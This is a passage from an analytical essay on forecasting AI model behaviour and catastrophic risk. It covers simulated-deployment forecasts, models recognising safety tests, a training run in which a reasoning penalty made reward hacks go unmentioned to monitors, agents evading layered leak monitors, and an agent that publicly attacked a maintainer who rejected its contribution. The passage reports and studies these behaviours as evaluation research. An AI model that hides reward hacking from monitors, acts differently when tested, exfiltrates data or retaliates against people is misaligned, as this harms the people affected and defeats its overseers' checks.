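| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

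The simulation gave early warning that GPT-5.4 would misstate the results of its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But over all 20 behaviors, it was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Its predictions were closer on 11 of the 20, but its average score under the logarithmic rule was slightly worse. They were closer on eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half, but on only three of the nine that stayed about the same. A developer would like to use the simulation only for the behaviors that are about to change, but doesn't know in advance which ones those are.

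This overall result depends on the category of stated falsehoods, without which the simulation would have come out ahead. Williams and colleagues originally registered GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made their method look better, and they corrected it after seeing the outcomes.

The largest error was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release in the simulated setting. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from the setting rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers suspect that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live service, and they have since changed this. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect setting.

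Forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviors, and the real rate was typically about one and a half times the forecast. If this happens again with the next model, OpenAI can raise its forecasts accordingly. Feedback this good lets a team find a large error within weeks, look for its cause and try again.

Outsiders can run a rougher version without access to OpenAI's records. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, but they still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 percent of the time.

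### Models that recognize tests

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for models to tell that they are being tested, which they can do in most safety tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in ten of every 1,000 conversations it takes to be real and in one of every 1,000 it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 95 percent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.45 per 1,000, about a seventh of the rate users will encounter.

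Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The copies recognized at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, and mistook 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

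A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the researchers also read the model's reasoning. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be checking or grading it in 62 to 76 percent of runs, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations. It explicitly stated that its alignment was being tested in 1 to 27 percent of these runs, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. In simulated deployments, these rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

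This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 treated the replayed chats much like real ones. It is weaker evidence about a future model that notices it is being tested but doesn't write that down. A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one, as when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while describing the people there as simulated.

Agents are harder to replay than chats. Replaying a chat requires only the text so far, but an agent may also open files, query a database and send messages. Giving an untested model access to the real systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to the network. A judge model shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated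 run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6 percent.

### Misbehavior that nobody detects

Since the same grader measures the forecast and the outcome, the two can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose a model lies in 400 of every 100,000 replies and the grader misses half of the lies. The forecast and the measured outcome will both be 200, and the forecaster will look perfectly calibrated. False positives also matter when the behavior is rare. GPT-5.4's measured rate of extremist content was 4.6 per 100,000, and a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 25,000 would produce nearly all of that.

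Several of OpenAI's graders also rely on the model's written reasoning. They count a falsehood as fabricated only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew better. If a later model stopped writing down its doubts, its measured rate of fabrication would fall even if it told users just as many falsehoods. Williams and colleagues accept that their measurements depend on the reasoning staying readable and honest.

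*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which something like this happened. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task properly, reached the model's written reasoning by accident. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while words about hacking in the reasoning became 61 percent less common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

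Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, from 1,000 to 1,260. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have found 888 at the start and about 801 at the end. It would have reported a 10 percent drop in hacks while the actual number rose and the number of silent hacks quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to training, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, and Google cites it as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. Google could count the unmentioned hacks only because it could also recognize them from the finished solutions. None of these figures would include a hack that left no trace in either the reasoning or the solution.

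### What a clean record can show

Even a perfect grader can't count events that don't occur in the sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing none is about 90 percent. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures a day.

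Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean record shows, which follows in four steps:

1. If each trial has a chance p of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the value of p at which a record this clean would happen only 5 percent of the time, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
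4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a failure rate above about 0.3 percent is hard to believe, but the trials do little to show whether the true rate is 0.2 percent or zero. To support a claim that failures are rarer than one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure under realistic conditions. That many trials are easy to collect if each one is a chat, but not if each one is a release.

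Years without a catastrophe are even less informative. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 on the first view and 0.999¹⁰ = 0.990 on the second. After such a decade, someone who initially thought the two experts equally likely to be right would favor the more optimistic one by only 52 to 48. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 254 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe in the first year would produce odds of ten to one in favor of the pessimist, but the information would come too late to be of much use.

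Software engineers met this problem decades ago. Aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of this kind prompted their earlier research. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an engineer could conclude from a program that had run for t₀ hours without failing. For someone who starts with no view about its failure rate, they derive the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing:

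t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Its chance of running another billion is one in a million. The engineer would need to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, before the program had an even chance of running a billion more. Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years.

An engineer can avoid this result by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable. But if testers can run the program for only 1,000 hours and want to claim that it will probably run for a million, nearly all the support for that claim has to come from the initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered what could justify such a belief. A good record with earlier programs helps only if the new one is similar, and they found that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.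 Engineers can build a bridge to carry far more than its normal load, but a safety margin like this is harder to build into software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under a single kind of stress. Both problems seem at least as serious for language models.

Some of the evidence they cite shows that a fault testers would never see can show up often after release. In several large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A company running one copy of the program could reasonably ignore such a fault, but with a million copies running, it would show up about 200 times a year.

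It took 30 years of space shuttle flights to settle the dispute over NASA's official estimate that one launch in 100,000 would end in disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger, found that this estimate came from management, while working engineers put the risk at roughly one in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions, killing 14 people. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

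*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the Challenger disaster to answer the complaint that AI forecasters have no objective probabilities. It argues that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that decision makers have to use rough expert estimates whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to ignore the estimates. But the engineers had much more evidence than forecasters of AI catastrophes have, since they had seen the seals in the booster rockets come back damaged and knew how often other rockets had failed.

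### When the argument may be wrong

Without a long record, a very low estimate of risk has to rest on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's estimate is really the probability of a catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that a decision maker needs is

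P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the total comes from that possibility, so lowering the report's figure would hardly change the total.

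The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill someone.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, began operating, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis relied on about 30 steps, and if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent.

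The argument had a flaw. It used the survival of the Earth, the Moon and the stars, which natural high-energy particles strike all the time, as evidence that such collisions are harmless. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Experts had relied on a flawed argument for five years, but correcting it lowered the estimate, so a flaw in an argument for safety does not mean that the thing is dangerous.

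Some estimates are far too small for any human argument to support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster from the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an arithmetic error in the calculation is many times larger than that.

One objection to this reasoning, that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it, holds for an estimate in the middle of the scale but not for an estimate of one in a billion, which has almost no room to fall. Independent arguments help answer a second objection, that nobody could ever show that anything is safe because any argument can be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a disaster would then require all of the arguments to fail. A later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider contains three such arguments: that the black holes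 would quickly evaporate, that even if they didn't, they could not become dangerous in the way critics feared, and that if they could, dense stars would already have died.

A more serious difficulty is that the corrected estimate needs two new probabilities, and one of them is nearly impossible to check. Auditors could count how often safety arguments contain a serious flaw, but not how often a catastrophe follows when they do. If the reader in the example had put the second probability at one in ten, the total would have been one in 10,000. At one in a million, it would have been about two in a billion.

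The point still limits what an AI developer can credibly say. Suppose a developer's analysis puts the risk of a catastrophe from a release at one in a million. If the analysis has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 percent if it were flawed, the overall risk is about one in 2,000. A 5 percent chance of serious error doesn't seem too pessimistic, since one of OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of more than ten, and those forecasts concerned common behavior that the team could measure directly. British nuclear regulators adopted a blunt version of this idea. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the regulators' guidelines never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

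The flawed-argument limit matters mainly for assurances that a release is almost perfectly safe. It hardly affects the much higher figures that many people and language models give for AI risk, because a small chance of error adds very little to an estimate that is already large. For example, it doesn't help decide whether a risk estimate of 10 percent should be 5 or 20 percent.

### Models held back and safeguards

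OpenAI can score its simulated forecasts only for the models it releases, just as the software reviewer never saw what her blocked updates would have done. This leaves a fairly small gap in its record for common misbehavior, because the simulation shows what the model would have replied. But a simulated reply that explains how to make a weapon doesn't show whether anyone would have made one.

If a developer keeps a powerful model for its own staff, it will see some outcomes, but only from a few thousand people whom it chose and can watch. A trial with 10,000 outside users has a similar weakness. If none of them misuses the model, then by the rule above, fewer than about three in 10,000 people like them would probably do so, but a company that vets its users has tried to exclude the people it is most worried about. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on its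 setting, and that nobody could use results from one setting to predict its reliability in another.

Safeguards hide outcomes in the same way. Suppose a developer estimates a 2 percent chance each year that people would use its model in a deadly attack, and believes that a filter would reduce this to 0.1 percent. It adds the filter, and ten years pass without an attack. That was 99 percent likely if the filter works as well as the developer thinks, but 82 percent likely even if the filter does nothing. The ten years without an attack are therefore only weak evidence about whether the filter works and whether the 2 percent estimate was right.

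The developer can count the requests that its filter blocks, but it can't tell from that count how many attacks the filter prevented. If the filter blocks 5,000 requests about dangerous viruses in a year, most may come from students and curious people, and the number that would have led to an attack could be zero or three.

After five years without serious harm, a company may decide that its precautions were excessive and relax them. But it has only observed the model with the precautions in place, and the danger without them could be many times greater. A forecaster who had warned of a disaster would look too pessimistic whether the precautions had prevented it or had never been needed.

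### Near misses and failing parts

An optimist can reply that a rare disaster usually requires several things to go wrong, each of which happens often enough to count. Suppose an AI agent tries to send secret data out of a company in one of every 1,000 jobs. An automatic monitor misses one attempt in 50, and a human reviewer misses one in 20. Multiplying the three rates gives one leak per million jobs. To support that figure directly, the company would need about three million jobs without a leak, but a few thousand trials are enough to estimate each of the three rates.

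This is a strong reply. It also gives a judge a way to practise, because the judge can forecast how often a monitor will fail and soon learn the actual rate.

As with the estimate for a pump and its backup, the multiplication is valid only if failures are independent, and here they probably aren't. An attempt that gets past the monitor is likely to be well disguised, and the reviewer might miss half of those instead of one in 20. Leaks would then be ten times as common, at one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Running several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

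The company could measure this dependence by staging 2,000 leaks. About 40 would get past the monitor, and the company could count how many of those the reviewer caught. Staged leaks may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but the test would still reveal a tenfold error of this kind.

A route to disaster that nobody has thought of is much harder to allow for. If one job in 50,000 leaks data through a channel that has no monitor, that channel will cause more leaks than the other route, but the multiplication won't include it. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers understood the physics, knew the stakes and had tested bombs before, but they left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Since omitted routes can only add to the risk, an estimate built from parts is more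 likely to be too low than too high, unless it also leaves out some important defence.

Near misses can reveal routes to harm that were missing from the list. Anthropic (2026) describes an incident in which a volunteer maintainer of widely used software rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind. Anyone who had put a low probability on an agent retaliating against a stranger should have raised that probability after the incident. But we can't infer from it how often agents retaliate, because nobody knows how many agents were rejected and did nothing, or how many similar attacks went unreported.

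Even with a good count of small accidents, estimating the chance of a disaster means extrapolating to accidents that are far larger. Suppose that in one year AI systems cause 100 accidents costing at least a million dollars, ten of which cost at least ten million. If accidents keep getting ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, one costing at least ten billion dollars should happen about once in 100 years. But ten accidents are a small sample, and the true ratio could easily be 6 or 16 instead of 10, which would change the estimate to about once in 20 years or once in 400. The estimate also assumes that the pattern continues at sizes nobody has observed, which it wouldn't if the worst accidents had different causes from the small ones.

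People can also learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. On some shuttle flights before Challenger, hot gas burned into the rubber seals of the booster rockets without causing an accident. In one case the damage went a third of the way through, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were never designed to burn at all, so any damage showed that something was wrong. Engineers and managers had the same near misses to learn from, but their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of a thousand.

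## Judgments about consequences years ahead

Suppose an education minister asks in 2026 whether AI tutors will make adults better at mathematics by 2046. Nobody will know the answer for 20 years. By then, tutors, schools and jobs may have changed so much that lessons from earlier classroom technology, such as television and laptops, no longer apply. And if adults do get better at mathematics, nobody will know how good they would have been without AI tutors.

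The minister's forecaster therefore has to cope with delay, drift and the lack of a comparison. Waiting solves only the delay, since a probability written down today will eventually be scored. By then, the world may no longer resemble the one in which the forecast was made, and the forecaster still won't know what would have happened otherwise.

Scoring forecasts that people made long ago avoids the delay, but Open Philanthropy learned little when it tried this. Few of the old forecasters had stated a probability, so nobody could check their calibration. Some may have been right only because the questions were easy, and there was usually no simple baseline forecast to compare theirs with. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, the people involved in even the best-known forecasting exercises had not gone back to score them.

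### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected avoid most of these faults. In 1988 and again in 1997, they asked people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about 40 possible changes to national borders. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. About a third specialized in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in border disputes.

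| Forecasts, all three time ranges | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.054 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.094 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.090 |

The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the others, mostly because they were better at telling which countries would change. The border specialists had no advantage. Calibration error was small in all four rows. A calibration part of 0.002 means the stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 4.5 percentage points.

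That is some evidence against the premise that judges become calibrated only by learning the outcomes of similar judgments, since presumably none of these people had seen how an earlier 25-year forecast of their own turned out. But they could learn from history, because by 1988 countries had been pursuing nuclear weapons, or deciding against them, for four decades.

The nuclear specialists also lost very little accuracy on longer-range forecasts. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives the specialists' AUROC as 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25. The other forecasters fell from 0.93 to 0.89 on the same questions, and on borders both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75. This is probably because nuclear proliferation has more regular causes. A country needs the technical means to build a bomb and leaders who think it worth the sanctions,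 and a specialist can look into both. Borders change for many local reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on secession in all of Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Canada.

The three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers were India, Pakistan and North Korea. On average, the specialists had given them a 71 to 75 percent chance of doing so within 25 years, while the others had given them 51 to 54 percent. The specialists' largest error was Iran, which they gave a 52 percent chance. Counting Iran as a nuclear power would have slightly increased their lead, so the result doesn't depend on how Iran is classified.

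This result depends on very few events. The analysis covers more than 2,600 forecasts about nuclear weapons, but every change came from those three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. They describe the period as placid, and such a period favors forecasters who expect little change.

The probability scale is a more serious problem for anyone interested in catastrophes. It went up in tenths, and forecasters had to answer zero if they thought a probability was below 5 percent. As a result, 65 percent of all judgments were zero. A zero could mean 4 percent or one in a million, so the study can't show whether people were calibrated about small risks.

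### How yearly risks add up

A person's 25-year forecast ought to fit their five-year forecast. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, whatever happened in earlier years, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4 percent. Adding the yearly risks gives 100 percent, and averaging them gives 1 percent. Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters came closer to the compounding formula than to addition, but most of those who started at 10 percent or more raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer.

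In 1997, the researchers also asked how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon in combat within various periods. The last two rows below give the formula's results for two constant yearly risks.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant risk of 0.5% a year | 5% | 12% | 22% | 39% |
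| Constant risk of 1.4% a year | 13% | 30% | 51% | 76% |

The specialists' averages are close to a constant risk of half a percent a year. The others' averages start at nearly three times that risk but reach almost the same figure for the century. They may still be coherent. Suppose someone thinks a yearly risk of zero and a yearly risk of 2 percent are equally likely. Their average yearly risk is 1 percent, but their risk for the century is 43 percent, rather than the 63 percent that a constant 1 percent a year would give. Averaging the answers of people who disagree lowers the figure for the century in the same way.

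Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists have the better Brier score so far, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. A single event would have reversed the ranking, as it would for any group that assigns a lower probability than others to a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The specialists' lead also does little to help estimate the risk by 2097, because the two groups give nearly the same answer.

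### The existential-risk tournament

The largest attempt to connect short-range accuracy with very long-range forecasts began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first scores.

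Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
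| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four misses, so they could be a single piece of bad luck. But similar misses keep happening, which makes bad luck less plausible. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during the year. AI solved one within months. Some of the experts Alexander cites still don't think there is anything wrong with the forecasts.

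Drift is a natural explanation, because forecasters had learned how fast AI improves from years in which it improved more slowly. But a general rule to expect more from technology would have made their forecasts about other technologies worse. They expected that by 2024 machines would remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

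Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

The correlations between accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-range questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore didn't show whose views about risk by 2100 to trust, as the organizers had hoped it would.

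The result doesn't show whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, because nobody knows the right answers for 2100. Suppose accuracy carries over perfectly and the true risk is 5 percent. Accurate forecasters would give estimates near 5 percent and inaccurate ones would scatter on both sides of it, so the correlation between accuracy and the size of the estimate could still be zero. Closer agreement among the accurate forecasters would be better evidence that accuracy carries over, but it would still be weak, since they could share a mistake.

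The result does show that these scores can't settle an argument between someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 10. One reason is that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Another is that many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and a good forecast of the price of hydrogen is little evidence that someone understands how an AI system might escape human control.

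Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument between superforecasters and the more pessimistic specialists didn't move either side much. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence on their own side when the result is less likely to embarrass them. That may be true, but an honest forecaster who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would produce the same pattern. The compounding formula can't be used to distinguish the two explanations, because it assumes that the risk is the same every year.

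More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. The question has a clear test and a deadline, but it partly measures Bostrom's opinion.

### AI forecasters at short range

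The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The main comparison is ForecastBench, which scores forecasts of whether figures such as share prices will rise and whether events listed on prediction markets will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, which ranked highest, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute had earlier projected parity in late 2026.

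The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the different questions asked since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself accepts that the comparison gets less reliable with time.

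*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different difficulty with the market questions. Forecasters receive the current market price, which is already a good forecast. As of August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price. Parity on these questions may therefore partly reflect how well both sides use the price.

A live contest that doesn't rely on the old baseline had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question over the summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

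None of this tests a forecast for 2046. A laboratory usually replaces a model within months, so a 25-year forecast would be scored long after the result could help correct the model that made it. Testing a model on past events, or training it on recent news as with OpenForecaster, covers only the short period since the model's knowledge cutoff.

### Growth that breaks

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids the delay by having models forecast a computer game. In Freeciv, several civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars, and a computer can play all of them. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report on each civilization's money, territory and history. They ask about later turns in steps of 30, up to turn 270, then let the game continue and score the answers. Models could read the reports almost perfectly, so their errors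 came from forecasting.

On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score of nine models worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns, the longest range. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at that range.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used the same game to test whether more capable models are better at looking far ahead. They asked 28 models to forecast amounts, such as how much gold a civilization would have. Each model gave five values for each amount, from one it thought the outcome had a 10 percent chance of falling below to one with a 90 percent chance. They then correlated the models' accuracy with their rank on an index of general capability. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

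The correlation was 0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210. The second figure is uncertain, but its whole plausible range, from −0.72 to −0.02, is negative.

Merrill and colleagues' explanation is that more capable models are better at spotting fast growth and follow it further. If a war then empties the treasury, the top of their range is much too high. We can see the cost in the part of the score that concerns the 90 percent value. If a model states q and the outcome is y, the loss is

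0.1 · (q − y) if y is below q, and 0.9 · (y − q) if y is above q

Suppose one model puts its 90 percent value at 1,000 gold and another puts it at 10,000. If war leaves the treasury with 300 gold, the lower forecast has a loss of 70 and the higher one 970. If growth continues and the treasury reaches 5,000, the lower forecast has a loss of 3,600 and the higher one only 500. The higher forecast does better when growth continues, but if that happens in only one game in ten, its average loss is 923, compared with 423 for the lower forecast.

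Four of the six quantities in the game can fall: money, territory, population and number of cities. At 210 turns, the more capable models did worse on all four. They did better on the number of technologies, which can't fall, and on an overall score that is protected from long declines. Only the result for money was statistically significant by itself.

Merrill and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial epidemics that grew faster and faster until a public-health measure reversed the growth. As a control, they used series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. They also used real data.

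| Series | Rank correlation of capability and accuracy at long range |
|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 |

The control suggests that a crash alone doesn't cause the reversal. Merrill and colleagues report the control's correlation as +0.61 in their main text and call it null in an appendix, but the more capable models didn't do worse in either case. They didn't test fast growth without a crash, where one would expect the bolder models to do well.

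Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth trend had broken, so these results can't show how often models fail this way. The measles data are better in this respect because they cover 1,339 outbreaks, both severe and mild. Still, measles outbreaks always rise and then fall, and the models saw only unlabelled numbers. When the researchers added one sentence saying the numbers described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks among the 23 models they compared went from −0.50 to −0.08.

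So not knowing what the numbers represent explains only part of the problem. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about these episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s, but followed the trend anyway and gave central estimates about seven million times too high. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date turned the correlation positive, but a model with that information may remember what happened.

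The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to make the problem worse. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 before and after this training. On series that crashed, it multiplied the long-range error at least tenfold in 41 percent of cases for the smaller model and 63 percent for the larger.

Yes-or-no scoring hid this because it ignores how far a forecast misses. If the cautious model and the bolder one both give a 30 percent chance that the treasury will exceed 500 gold, and it ends at 300, both get a Brier score of 0.09, even if one of them also gave some chance to 10,000. When Merrill and colleagues turned the models' amounts into yes-or-no forecasts, more capable models tended to score better, with a correlation of +0.50. Scoring the same answers as amounts gave a correlation of −0.51.

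The more capable models were better calibrated at the top of the range. At 210 turns, 61 percent of outcomes fell below the models' 90 percent values, on average, for the four quantities that can fall. Most models had set these values too low, and the more capable ones came closer to 90 percent. They still did worse overall because their overshoots were so large. On measles, the average error of five models was above 100,000 cases. Which score matters depends on the decision. A hospital that only needs to know whether it will run out of beds can use the yes-or-no forecast, but one that builds enough beds for the top of the range could waste a lot of money.

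The newest model in these tests was Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may do better. In the game, the reversal was no weaker among models that reasoned before answering, so more reasoning doesn't seem to be an easy fix.

The models projected continued growth just before the trend broke, while the people in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would progress. A question about the effects of AI in 2046 also involves a quantity that is growing fast now and may not continue to, and neither record shows which of these errors to correct for.

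### What would have happened otherwise

Many questions about consequences are about a choice. Suppose a government wants to know whether a tax on AI chips would raise unemployment. A forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of high unemployment in ten years if the tax passes and 20 percent if it doesn't. Only one of these forecasts will be scored, because the tax will either pass or not. The forecaster will therefore never get a score for the difference between them, which is what the government wants to know.

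Collecting many such forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary outcomes can be used only to check predictions of what will follow an event, not what the event will cause. As Alexander points out, a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad. A forecaster who says that a bad economy is more likely if that party wins can be perfectly calibrated, even if the party's policies would improve it.

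AI forecasters may be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the difference was significant when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

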